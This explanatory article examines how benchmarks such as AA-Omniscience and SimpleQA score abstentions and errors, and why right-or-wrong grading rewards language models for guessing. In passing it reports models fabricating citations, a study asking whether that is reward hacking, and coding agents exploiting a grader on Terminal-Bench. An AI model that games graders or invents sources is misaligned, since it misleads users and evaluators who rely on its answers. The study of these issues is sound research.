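Most published results are less detailed than this and give only one or two figures for each model. A prominent example is *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models independently of their developers. It was introduced with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science. The answers are short, exact facts that only an expert would be likely to know, and the models have to answer without searching the web.

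The instructions tell the model that admitting it doesn't know is better than answering incorrectly, but not how much better, so they disclose only part of the rubric.

A second language model then puts each response into one of four classes. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The answer 24.8 is correct, 25 is partially correct, 28.0 is incorrect, and a statement that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted. Hedged guesses can also count as not attempted. In an example that Jackson and colleagues give to the grading model, a model answers that it doesn't know who proposed a thought experiment, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The response counts as not attempted even though Ginet is right.

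Let c, p, i and a be the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and abstaining responses. The Omniscience Index is

100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a).

It runs from −100 to 100. This is an error penalty with L = 1, except that partially correct answers score 0, as abstentions do. The benchmark's hallucination rate is

i / (p + i + a).

The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer, rather than a partial answer or none, when it doesn't give a fully correct one.

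For a model that abstains on all 6,000 questions, c, p and i are 0 and a is 6,000. Its index is 100 × 0/6,000 = 0, and its hallucination rate is 0/6,000 = 0, the best possible. Jackson and colleagues report that an index of 0 would have ranked fourth among the 36 models they tested, since only three scored above zero. Even the model that abstained most attempted 42 percent of the questions, and the next attempted 65 percent.

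They suggest that a future version could deduct half a point per error instead of a whole one. A model that answers everything and is right half the time would then score 25 instead of 0. The silent model would still score 0, but more models would rank above it. The change would also lower the answering threshold from one half to one third, which would encourage more guessing.

The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answers wrongly out of all those it doesn't answer correctly, though it is easy to misread as the share of its answers that are wrong. At launch, GPT-5 had an accuracy of 39 percent and a hallucination rate of 81 percent, while the smaller Claude 4.5 Haiku had 16 and 26 percent. Out of 100 questions, GPT-5 gave 39 correct answers and about 49 wrong ones (81 percent of the remaining 61), and Haiku gave 16 correct answers and about 22 wrong ones. Leaving partial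 answers aside, GPT-5 answered about 88 questions and got 56 percent of them wrong, while Haiku answered about 38 and got 58 percent wrong. Anyone who relied on an answer from either model therefore ran about the same risk, although GPT-5's hallucination rate was about three times Haiku's.

### The latest scores

Models have improved a great deal since launch, when the best index was 4.8, by Claude 4.1 Opus. GPT-6 Astra led a later leaderboard with 6,000 questions, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, with 44. In October 2026 the company replaced the test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions and omits those that had become too easy, so the old and new scores aren't comparable.

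Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) puts Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on the new version of AA-Omniscience, with a score of 54. It answered 58 percent of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 11 percent. Claude Opus 5.5 came second with 48, despite a hallucination rate of 50 percent, the same as GPT-6 Astra's. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 68 percent correct and a score of 46. Those figures imply about 22 wrong answers per hundred questions and a hallucination rate of about 69 percent.

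The table compares four of these models with one that never answers. The company publishes the scores at L = 1 and most of the accuracies and hallucination rates. The other figures follow from the definitions. Those for L = 9 are rounded to the nearest 5 because rounding errors in the published figures grow ninefold.

| Model | Correct per 100 | Wrong per 100 | Hallucination rate | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 9 |
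|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 11% | 54 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 50% | 48 | −90 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 4% | 46 | 30 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 69% | 46 | −130 |
| Always "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

These results date from late October and early November 2026. By November 18, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon held the top three places on Artificial Analysis' broader Intelligence Index (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026).

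Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 have the same score at L = 1, but Fable gives 20 more correct answers and 20 more wrong ones per hundred questions. A user would probably prefer Fable if they could easily check its answers, and Argon otherwise. Fable ranks first with no penalty for errors, Carbon ranks first at L = 1, and Argon overtakes Carbon at about L = 4. At L = 9, both Claude models score far below the model that never answers. This calculation assumes that the models would give the same answers under a heavier penalty, but they might abstain more if the instructions stated the penalty.

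Accuracy alone doesn't show which model knows most. Carbon gave no full answer, right or wrong, to about 37 of every 100 questions, compared with about 10 for Fable. If Carbon had guessed on those 37 and got 10 right, it would have matched Fable's accuracy.

### When a correct answer makes the rate worse

The hallucination rate rewards a model for abstaining even when it could answer correctly. Suppose a model gives 40 correct answers and 30 wrong ones and abstains on 30 questions. Its rate is 30/60, or 50 percent, because the denominator excludes correct answers. If it then answers one of the skipped questions correctly, the rate rises to 30/59, or 50.8 percent, even though it has made no new error. Unless a model makes no errors at all, it would therefore get the lowest rate by withholding even the answers it is certain of.

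A model that knows very little can therefore have a low hallucination rate. The lowest rate on the older leaderboard was 1 percent, by MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. At least 98 percent of its responses that weren't fully correct must have been abstentions or partial answers. Because it made so few errors, its index was almost equal to its accuracy. No model's index was above 44, so MiniCPM5-1B can't have answered more than about 45 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 67 percent for the most accurate model.

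The Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests into one score out of 100, has part of this problem because it uses the hallucination rate. According to the company's methodology, accuracy on AA-Omniscience contributes up to 10 points and 1 minus the hallucination rate contributes up to 5. A model that never answers gets 0 points for accuracy and 5 for avoiding hallucinations. A model that answers every question in full and is right 45 percent of the time gets 4.5 points for accuracy, but none for avoiding hallucinations, because all its other answers are wrong and its hallucination rate is therefore 100 percent. Its total is half a point lower than that of the model that never answers.

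Replacing an abstention with a correct answer can lower the total. A model with 70 correct answers, 25 wrong ones and 5 abstentions gets 7 points for accuracy and 5 × (1 − 25/30), or about 0.83, for avoiding hallucinations, which adds up to 7.83. If it turns one abstention into a correct answer, it gets 7.1 and 5 × (1 − 25/29), or about 0.69, a total of 7.79. In general, this change lowers the total when the hallucination rate is more than about twice the share of questions the model doesn't get right. For Claude Fable 5.1, that share is 32 percent and the hallucination rate is about 69 percent, so replacing an "I don't know" with a correct answer gains it roughly nothing.

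## Why does right-or-wrong grading reward guessing?

AA-Omniscience deducts a point for a wrong answer, but most popular tests deduct nothing. Kalai and colleagues argued in a September 2025 preprint, and again in *Nature* in April 2026, that this is one reason language models still hallucinate. In their account, learning to predict text leaves a model with gaps in its knowledge, and it tends to fill them with plausible inventions. Developers then compare models on tests that give credit for a lucky guess and none for "I don't know", so they have less reason to train models not to invent answers. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, and the fourth, Santosh Vempala, is at Georgia Tech.

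### No belief justifies abstaining

The claim about tests rests on a result that Kalai and colleagues call Observation 1, which has a short proof. A grader gives each plausible response a score of 1 or 0. Every abstention scores 0, and at least one other response scores 1. The model knows these rules but not which responses score 1, so its beliefs about the answer amount to a probability distribution over possible graders. Observation 1 states that an abstention never has the highest expected score, whatever those beliefs are.

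The proof starts from the fact that some response is sure to score 1. The probability that at least one of several things happens can't exceed the sum of their separate probabilities. Adding up over all plausible responses, of which there are finitely many, therefore gives

Σ Pr[g(r) = 1] ≥ 1.

At least one term in this sum must be positive. Abstentions always score 0, so that term must belong to an answer, and that answer has an expected score above 0.

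The inequality also shows how many points a guess is worth. If there are n possible answers, the most likely one has a probability of at least 1/n, so guessing it earns at least 1/n of a point on average. That is at least 1/365 of a point for a stranger's birthday and a quarter of a point for a multiple-choice question with four options.

The proof doesn't depend on how the model works, so a model that can search the web still scores better by guessing whenever its search fails. The proof doesn't cover questions to which "I don't know" is the correct answer, and a few tests include these. For example, one question in a benchmark for social bias describes a Christian and a Muslim running from a bombing and asks who probably planted the bomb.

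### Why there is something to guess

A base model, which is a language model that has only learned to predict text, will write some false statements even if all its training text is true. Kalai and colleagues show why by comparing two tasks, writing valid responses and telling valid responses from false ones. A model can do the second by checking whether it gives a response more than a certain probability. They prove that the model's error rate in writing is at least about twice its error rate in sorting an even mixture of valid and false responses. A model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones will therefore write false ones.

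For arbitrary facts like birthdays, they also give a bound that depends on something easy to count. The singleton rate, sr, is the share of training examples that state a fact found nowhere else in the training data. If there are N examples and every question has at least m wrong answers, then with a probability of at least 99 percent

error rate ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It compares how often the model writes responses it assigns high probability with how often those responses occur in the training text. Ordinary training to predict text tends to make δ small.

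Suppose the training data contain 100 million statements of birthdays and 20 percent of them are singletons. With m = 364 and δ = 0, the bound is 0.2 − 0.005 − 0.015, so the model gets at least 18 percent wrong. With only a million statements, the third term grows to 0.118 and the minimum error rate falls to about 8 percent.

Singletons matter because they indicate how many facts are missing from the data. Alan Turing used the same idea to estimate the chance that the next item in a sample will be new. If a fifth of the birthdays in the data appear once, about a fifth of those in further text from the same source will be new to the model. A calibrated model states birthdays as often as its training text does, so it will often write a date even for a person it has never read about. In their supplement, Kalai and colleagues construct a model that memorizes every birthday it has seen and picks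 the others at random. Its error rate in this example would be at most about 20.1 percent, so the bound is close to the best possible.

The bound doesn't imply any errors about national capitals, which all appear many times in the training data, and models rarely get those wrong. It also doesn't explain why models invent references to books and articles, since most publications are mentioned in several places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would.

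These errors are unavoidable only for calibrated base models. A program that looks up answers in a fixed list, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Later training could move a model in that direction, but it would make the model less calibrated, as measured by δ.

### What ten benchmarks pay

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four influential leaderboards in June 2025 to find out whether popular tests encourage guessing. Nine of the ten gave no credit for abstaining.

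| How the benchmark grades | Benchmarks | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice or exact match | GPQA, MMLU-Pro, BBH, MuSR | None |
| Comparison with a reference answer | Omni-MATH, MATH (level 5), Humanity's Last Exam | None |
| Automatic checks that the model followed instructions | IFEval | None |
| Tests run on the model's code | SWE-bench | None |
| Ten-point scale applied by a language model | WildBench | Partial |

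The exception, WildBench, uses real conversations between people and chatbots. Under its grading instructions, a response that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4 points, and a fair response with flaws such as factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. "I don't know" could therefore score lower than an answer that is partly made up.

The survey covers prominent benchmarks rather than a random sample, and one of the four leaderboards belongs to a project with hundreds of other tests, some of which accept "I don't know". But guessing can raise scores even more than Observation 1 implies. Language models grade several of the ten benchmarks and sometimes accept a long wrong answer. Answer keys contain mistakes too. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) cites a review that found errors in about 6.5 percent of the questions in MMLU, an older multiple-choice exam. A model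 that repeats the key's mistake gets the point, while one that abstains because the question makes no sense gets nothing.

### A higher score with more errors

Kalai and colleagues also compared GPT-5-mini with an older OpenAI model, o4-mini, on SimpleQA, with and without a note telling the models to guess if unsure.

| Model | Instructions | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
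| GPT-5-mini | Question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | Guess if unsure | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | Guess if unsure | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Without the note, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini but made over three times as many errors. With the note, GPT-5-mini was the more accurate model. The note made almost no difference to o4-mini, which was already answering nearly every question. Its original lead therefore came from guessing more often rather than from greater knowledge.

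A very small penalty for errors would have reversed the first result. The models differ by 4.6 percentage points in correct answers and 56 in wrong ones, so GPT-5-mini scores higher if each wrong answer loses more than about 0.08 points.

Penalizing errors also changes how other models rank. Ravikumar rescored published SimpleQA results for eight older models, subtracting one point for each wrong answer. GPT-4o fell from second place to sixth, just below Claude 3 Haiku, which had answered only a quarter of the questions and got 5.1 percent of the total right.

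### Do the tests make models guess?

The reward for guessing matters little unless something pushes models towards higher scores. OpenAI concedes in its summary of the research that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". Ravikumar separates three places where an incentive can act: the reward during training, the choice of which model to release, and decisions about the product built around it. A benchmark can influence training if developers train on its questions or copy its scoring, and releases if they choose the version with the highest score.

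The evidence that right-or-wrong grading affects which models developers release is indirect. Kalai and colleagues note that Google and OpenAI have published results on many of the surveyed benchmarks when presenting new models. In their own tests, a simple check that made four leading models abstain when their answers conflicted lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would leave it out. Judging models by accuracy gives developers a motive to prefer ones that guess, but this evidence doesn't show that any developer acted on it. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it scored slightly lower than o4-mini on SimpleQA.

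The evidence about training is better. Developers often improve a model's reasoning with reinforcement learning, which reinforces high-scoring attempts. If this training rewards only correct final answers, it uses the same right-or-wrong grading as the benchmarks. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) tested four models on three sets of unanswerable questions, before and after such training. All four were much less likely to decline to answer after the training.

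The effect can reach tasks that have little to do with the training problems. Ravikumar describes an experiment in which Yin and colleagues (2026) trained a model on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The model became more likely to try to use software tools that weren't available, even though the math problems involved no tools. Ravikumar also cites Kirichenko and colleagues (2025), who compared two pairs of models with and without extra training in reasoning. Across 20 datasets, the extra training made abstention worse by an average of 24 percent.

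These comparisons show what happens after training, but training changes a model in many ways at once. A cleaner test changes only the reward for declining. In *KnowRL* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model declined more often and made fewer errors when declining earned a positive reward. Wrong answers increased significantly when declining earned −1 instead. This is good evidence that the reward affects guessing, although −1 is harsher than the zero that most benchmarks give for declining.

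*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested a related idea, that training teaches models to invent sources because invented sources look good to anyone who doesn't check them. Naboulsi put 900 questions to 12 open models, made up of three families at four stages of training each. On questions about obscure but real publications and court cases, the estimated share of responses with a fabricated citation rose from 4.8 percent for base models to 56.7 percent at the final stage. Asking for at least two citations raised the fabrication rate from 34 to 74 percent in models past the base stage, but lowered it from 9 to 1 percent in base models.

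However, Naboulsi's preregistered prediction failed. If the reward for looking well sourced was responsible, fabrication should have risen most sharply for obscure works, where a real citation is hard to produce, but it rose about as much for famous ones. The low starting point is also partly an artifact, because base models rarely cite anything. One gave a citation in 5 percent of its responses, compared with 76 percent after training. And a model that has learned to follow instructions may supply two citations simply because someone asked for two. Naboulsi concludes that the reward is a possible but unproven cause, and that proof would require changing the reward during training.

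### Other explanations for guessing

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, argue that the underlying cause is the model's architecture rather than its rewards. On this view, a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, can only continue a text plausibly. It has no mechanism for withholding an answer, and its internal probabilities measure how common a pattern is in text, not whether the model knows something. Rewards can therefore change the style of the output but can't enable the model to detect when it has run out of facts. Their remedy is an external program that checks each claim against a structured store of knowledge and forces an abstention if the claim fails.

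But "I don't know" is also a continuation of a text, and models can learn to write it. Ackermann and Emanuilov accept this, so the disagreement is about whether a model can learn when to write it. GPT-5-mini's results suggest that it can, at least roughly. The model was right on 43 percent of the SimpleQA questions it chose to answer. When told to guess, it was right on only about 9 percent of the questions it had previously skipped, assuming its accuracy on the others stayed the same. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) also cites evidence that larger models can judge their own answers reasonably well on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions.

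Giving a model an external checker wouldn't remove the incentive to guess. Observation 1 applies to any system that can abstain, so under right-or-wrong grading the model would still score higher if it guessed whenever the checker found nothing.

Another objection is that hallucination is mathematically inevitable. In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) prove this for every model that a computer can run. They put all such models in a numbered list and define the truth so that it differs from the first model's response to the first question, the second model's to the second, and so on, which means every model gets at least one question wrong.

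In this proof, however, a model that says "I don't know" counts as hallucinating, because its response differs from the truth. A second proof, about whether computer programs will ever stop running, allows only yes or no as an answer. Both proofs therefore treat "I don't know" much as right-or-wrong grading does. They show that no model can answer everything correctly, as Kalai and colleagues also say, but they don't show that a model must state falsehoods. A theorem by Bastounis and colleagues (2024), which Ravikumar discusses, shows that a system that reasons consistently and always answers must hallucinate on some classes of problems. It can avoid this only by working out when to say "I don't know".

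People's preferences may also encourage guessing. Developers often train models on human judgments of which response is better, and *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* notes that raters prefer responses that agree with them. Raters may also reward the appearance of evidence. Naboulsi trained a program to choose between responses using only superficial features of their citations, without checking whether the sources existed. It chose responses from models trained beyond the base stage 86 percent of the time, mainly because those models cited more.

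This explanation is also about incentives, but the grader is a person or a program that imitates one, so changing how benchmarks are scored wouldn't remove the problem. Kalai and colleagues also cite evidence that human feedback has reduced some false claims, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Raters can probably spot a well-known myth more easily than a wrong birthday.

### Would users accept more abstention?

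Developers may also have commercial reasons to prefer a model that guesses. Wei Xing, who works on AI at the University of Sheffield, argues that users want confident answers to any question and that measuring uncertainty takes extra computation. According to Futurism's *Cure Worse Than the Disease*, Xing expects people would quickly leave ChatGPT if it answered "I don't know" even 30 percent of the time.

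How users would react to "I don't know" probably depends on what they ask. SimpleQA includes questions such as which years Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president, and few users would be surprised if a chatbot didn't know. Many questions users ask are easier, so GPT-5-mini's high abstention rate on SimpleQA's questions is weak evidence of how often it would abstain in everyday use.

The point about cost has some merit. The check that Kalai and colleagues tested takes three calls to the model instead of one, because the model generates two answers and then compares them. But recognizing ignorance can also take little computation. In Kalai and colleagues' example, a small model that knows no Māori can easily say so, while a model that knows a little has to judge how confident to be in its answer. If Xing is right about the market, better tests might not be enough to make companies release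 more cautious models.

Another objection is that companies don't need better tests because they can train models to be honest. Ravikumar acknowledges that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all made their models better at abstaining this way. Ravikumar replies that such training helps when a model detects its own uncertainty, but conjectures that it helps less when the model is confident in a wrong answer. Ravikumar would stop calling benchmark reform necessary if training alone brought errors below 10 percent on a suitable test of unanswerable questions.

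Gemini 4 Argon rarely hallucinates on AA-Omniscience, but Google released it after that benchmark began penalizing errors. Its low hallucination rate could come from honesty training, the new scoring, or both.

### Scoring in late 2026

Ravikumar wrote in September 2026 that the dominant benchmarks still give no credit for abstaining. But Ravikumar's four examples, MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K, date from 2019 to 2021 and are no longer used to compare the best models.

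Newer tests have only partly moved away from right-or-wrong grading. The Intelligence Index gives a little weight to avoiding hallucinations. HLE-Diamond, the refined version of Humanity's Last Exam, collects confidence scores, but that doesn't by itself reward abstaining. Humanity's First Exam still gives no credit for abstaining.

Some grading changes address cheating without affecting the reward for honesty. Naboulsi reports that since August 2026, Artificial Analysis has given attempts at Terminal-Bench, one of its tests for coding agents, a score of zero when it identifies them as exploiting the grader. An agent that admits it can't do the task also gets zero, because it hasn't passed.

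## Do test-takers answer less when wrong answers cost points?

Exam boards dealt with guessing long before AI developers did. A student who marks a five-option multiple-choice test at random will get about a fifth of the questions right, and under right-or-wrong grading those points count as much as any others. Formula scoring takes them away again. If each question has k options, a correct answer earns 1 point, a blank earns 0 and a wrong answer loses 1/(k − 1) points. A random guess is right with probability 1/k and wrong with probability (k − 1)/k, so on average it earns

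1/k − (k − 1)/k × 1/(k − 1) = 0.

With five options, the deduction is a quarter of a point. The SAT, the American college admission test, worked this way until 2016.

### Why students leave blanks

Under formula scoring, the answering threshold for a question with k options is 1/k, the chance that a blind guess is right. A student's best option is always at least that likely to be correct, because the probabilities of the options add to 1. A student who wants the highest average score therefore never gains by leaving a blank. Anyone who can rule out one of five options gains an average of 1/16 of a point by guessing among the other four.

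Budescu and Bar-Hillel (1993) made this argument in *To Guess or Not to Guess*, a decision-theoretic analysis of formula scoring. They pointed out that exams typically combined the formula with instructions that discouraged guessing. A student who obeyed the instructions could then score lower than an equally knowledgeable one who ignored them.

Students leave some questions blank when wrong answers lose points. In *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess* (2014), Baldiga gave people practice questions from SAT subject tests and varied whether a wrong answer lost points. Without a penalty, everyone answered every question. With a small penalty and a test presented as an SAT, women answered significantly fewer questions than men, although they knew the material equally well and were equally confident. Differences in attitude to risk explained less than half of this gap. People who skipped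 questions scored worse than others with the same knowledge.

A student's attitude to risk changes how sure they must be before answering. If they mind losing a point m times as much as they value gaining one, a penalty of L feels like a penalty of mL. They then answer only if p, their chance of being right, is above mL/(1 + mL).

| How much a lost point matters | Threshold at L = 1/4 | Threshold at L = 1 | Threshold at L = 3 |
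|---|---|---|---|
| Half as much as a point gained (m = 0.5) | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| The same (m = 1) | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Twice as much (m = 2) | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.86 |

If a student has a 30 percent chance of being right on each of ten questions, answering all ten at L = 1/4 earns 1.25 points on average. A student with m = 1 answers them, but one with m = 2 and the same knowledge leaves them blank and scores 1.25 points less on average. Exam scores therefore depend on students' attitude to risk as well as their knowledge of the subject.

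Budescu and Bar-Hillel concluded that exams should simply count correct answers. Everyone's threshold for answering is then 0, however they feel about losing points. The College Board made this change to the SAT in 2016, saying it wanted students to give their best answer to every question without risking a deduction. Counting only correct answers works for an exam that ranks people, because nobody relies on a student's guesses for information. A test of language models has more reason to penalize errors, because people rely on what the models tell them.

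People can also make their answers more accurate overall by withholding those they feel least sure of, though they then say less. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites 1996 research on this by Koriat and Goldsmith, who studied how people report what they remember.

### Telling a model the rules

In their 2026 experiment, Kalai and colleagues used an open rubric, meaning that they stated the scoring rule in a short instruction added to each question. For a threshold of 0.75, they instructed the model to abstain if its probability of being correct was below 75 percent, and stated that abstaining would earn 75 percent of the credit for a correct answer. When there was no penalty for errors, they instructed the model never to abstain.

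Their 2025 preprint stated the rule as a deduction instead, and it misprints the penalty for a threshold of 75 percent as 2 points. The right figure is 3, as Moon (2026) points out in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two thirds. A model that was 70 percent sure of its answer would be instructed to abstain, but answering would earn it 0.1 points on average.

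The experiment tested four leading models of early 2026 on the SimpleQA questions, with penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. According to *Reproducing the experiments for the paper*, OpenAI's guide to the code, each model answered every question twice at each penalty, and GPT-4.1 graded the answers. The models also answered the questions with no rubric. Those prompts didn't mention a penalty, so the researchers could collect the answers once and rescore them at each penalty. All the runs together cost $2,778.56. The guide lists the OpenAI model as GPT-5.2, but the article calls it GPT-5.

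The four models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough to avoid negative scores at penalties of L = 3 and L = 9. At L = 3, they should have answered only when they were more than 75 percent confident, but more than a quarter of their answers were wrong. At L = 9, more than a tenth were wrong.

Kalai and colleagues also tested the safeguard of having each model answer twice and abstain if its answers conflicted.

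Suppose each attempt at a question has a 50 percent chance of being right, and two wrong attempts match one time in five. Without the safeguard, the model is right half the time. With it, the model is right 25 percent of the time, when both attempts are correct, and wrong 5 percent of the time, when both give the same wrong answer. It abstains the other 70 percent of the time. The safeguard halves the model's accuracy but raises its score from 0 to 0.2 at L = 1 and from −1 to 0.1 at L = 3.

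GPT-5's results followed this pattern. The safeguard lowered its ordinary accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42 but raised its score from 0.18 to 0.30 when the stated penalty for a wrong answer was 1. Under the open rubric, a developer would therefore have a reason to adopt the safeguard.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users seldom state a threshold. An open rubric therefore measures whether a model can adjust to a stated penalty, not how cautious it is when someone asks a question without stating one.

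### Penalties of up to 100 points

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, raised the penalty much further. They tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, on 1,319 school math problems from GSM8K, 1,273 medical exam questions from MedQA and 448 graduate-level science questions from GPQA. They told the models to maximize their expected reward, with 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a loss of 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer. A control condition allowed abstention but mentioned no penalty.

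No model abstained on the medical questions in about 70,000 responses. About 14,000 of those responses carried a penalty of 100 points for a wrong answer, so a model should have answered only if it was more than 99 percent sure. The models got between 6 and 36 percent of the questions wrong. A model that gets 6 percent wrong averages −0.56 points per question with a penalty of 25 and −5.06 with a penalty of 100. The models also almost never abstained on the math problems.

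When the penalty is small, at L = 1 or even L = 5, a model that is right 94 percent of the time should answer most questions. The failure is that models answer just as often when the penalty rises to L = 25 and L = 100.

The penalty had some effect on harder questions. On GPQA, GPT-4o abstained on 4.91 percent of questions without a penalty and 20.76 percent at L = 100, while DeepSeek-V3 went from 1.56 to 10.94 percent. But GPT-4o still answered almost four fifths of the questions at L = 100, even though no model's baseline accuracy on the test was above 74 percent.

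Mohamadi and colleagues also read the models' reasoning. In one GSM8K problem, with a penalty of 5, DeepSeek-V3 had to add up two people's salaries after a raise. It wrote that the problem didn't give the size of one raise and that "I don't know" would be safest, then answered 99,076.92. This answer counted as wrong, although it is the correct total if both salaries rose by 40 percent.

When penalties are very large, scores partly reflect the quality of the answer key. At L = 100, if one in every hundred entries in the key is wrong, a model that never makes a mistake still loses 100 points for each wrong entry and averages 0.99 − 1 = −0.01 per question, so it would score better by not answering at all.

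### Models that doubt their answers and give them anyway

A model might keep answering despite penalties because its confidence is high or because low confidence doesn't lead it to abstain. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* by asking ten models to state their confidence with each answer. They used penalties from 0.1 to 100 for wrong answers and three sets of questions, the hardest being Humanity's Last Exam. The models almost never abstained, and their stated confidence hardly changed with the penalty.

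The researchers then stopped letting the models decide whether to answer and discarded every answer whose stated confidence fell below the threshold. The table shows average scores on Humanity's Last Exam for penalties of 10 or more. Wang and colleagues divide each score by 1 + L so they can average across penalties.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Score with the model's own decisions | Score with the threshold applied afterwards |
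|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 76% | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Always "I don't know" | – | 0 | 0 |

At L = 10, the confidence threshold for answering is 91 percent. GPT-5-mini's stated confidence averaged 67 percent, so it should have withheld many of the answers it gave. Withholding the answers below the threshold removed most of its losses. Telling the models to use their confidence to decide whether to abstain made almost no difference.

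Even after this correction to their decisions, all ten models scored below zero, worse than if they had answered nothing, because their confidence was too high. Gemini 3 Flash's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by about 50 percentage points on average.

Wang and colleagues concede that a model's stated confidence may also be a poor guide to what drives its decision. A model that writes "67 percent" might have internal signals that correspond to a higher figure.

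### How far models adjust

Some studies, including two that Moon describes, have found larger adjustments. In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu and colleagues (2025) told models the rewards and penalties for multiple-choice questions. Leading models refused more often as the penalty grew, but they did not always make the choices that would have maximized their score. They chose better when the researchers presented the decision on its own or split the task into answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected score.

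Kumaran and colleagues (2026) gave models a confidence threshold directly and also found that they abstained more as it rose. But GPT-4o abstained on 47 percent of questions when the threshold was only 10 percent. At that level a model should answer unless it has almost no idea, so GPT-4o was probably far too cautious. A model can therefore abstain more as the stated threshold rises while its actual threshold is well above or below the stated one, much like the students with different attitudes to risk.

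In all of these studies, models adjust less accurately than the scoring rule requires. The studies differ on whether models adjust at all, probably partly because they use different types of questions. GPT-5-mini abstained on most SimpleQA questions with no penalty mentioned, but it almost never abstained on Humanity's Last Exam, even when errors cost up to 100 points. SimpleQA asks for isolated facts, which a model either recalls or doesn't. Working through a reasoning problem always produces some result, which the model may report even if the steps were doubtful. GPT-4o did abstain on some GPQA questions, though, so models don't always answer reasoning problems.

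How a rubric describes the payoffs also matters. Zong and colleagues asked GPT-5 mini questions from PopQA, a set of factual questions, many about obscure subjects, and told it how many points a correct answer, a wrong answer and an abstention would each score. Whenever the model abstained, they made it guess, to count the correct answers it had withheld. The shares in the last column are calculated from the error rates they report.

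| Correct answer | Wrong answer | Abstention | Threshold for the highest score | Share GPT-5 mini answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0.4 | 0.70 | about 69% |
| 100 | −1 | 0.4 | 0.01 | about 75% |
| 1 | −100 | 0.4 | 0.994 | about 69% |
| 1 | −1 | 40 | never answer | about 43% |

The model answered as often with a penalty of 100 for wrong answers as with a penalty of 1, though the larger penalty should have made it withhold nearly every answer it wasn't certain of. Raising the reward for abstaining made it answer much less often, but it still answered more than two fifths of the questions when "I don't know" earned forty times as much as a correct answer. At that reward, it should have stopped answering altogether. People in Baldiga's experiment, by contrast, began to skip questions when a wrong answer carried only a small penalty.

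### A sentence that does more than the penalty

The most recent of these tests suggests that many abstentions under an open rubric depend little on the stated threshold. In November 2026, Moon tested four small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each at three stages of training, and other open models of up to 32 billion parameters. Moon asked short factual questions under the rubric Kalai and colleagues had used. In half of the conditions, Moon added a line telling the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain".

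The table gives the share of 500 questions on which the models abstained.

| Model | Rubric only, t = 0.5 | Rubric only, t = 0.9 | With the added line, t = 0.5 | With the added line, t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 versions | 24% | 19% | 93% | 92% |
| OLMo 3 7B, final version | 80% | 68% | 97% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53% | 59% | 88% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 19% | 63% | 66% |
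| Phi-4 (14B) | 17% | 14% | 38% | 41% |

The added line had a far larger effect than the threshold. Even when the question included no scoring rule, it raised abstention from 4 to 54 percent on average. A plain request to say "I don't know" when the model didn't know the answer, with no threshold mentioned, produced 55 percent abstention, compared with 20 percent for the rubric with a threshold of 0.75. In an extreme case, Zong and colleagues told a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to say "I don't know" if uncertain, and it answered only 0.2 percent of the PopQA questions.

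With the added line, the models abstained 91 percent of the time at t = 0.75, but they abstained just as much at t = 0.5. The high rate at 0.75 therefore doesn't show that they were responding to a demanding threshold. An evaluation has to vary the threshold to find out whether a model follows it.

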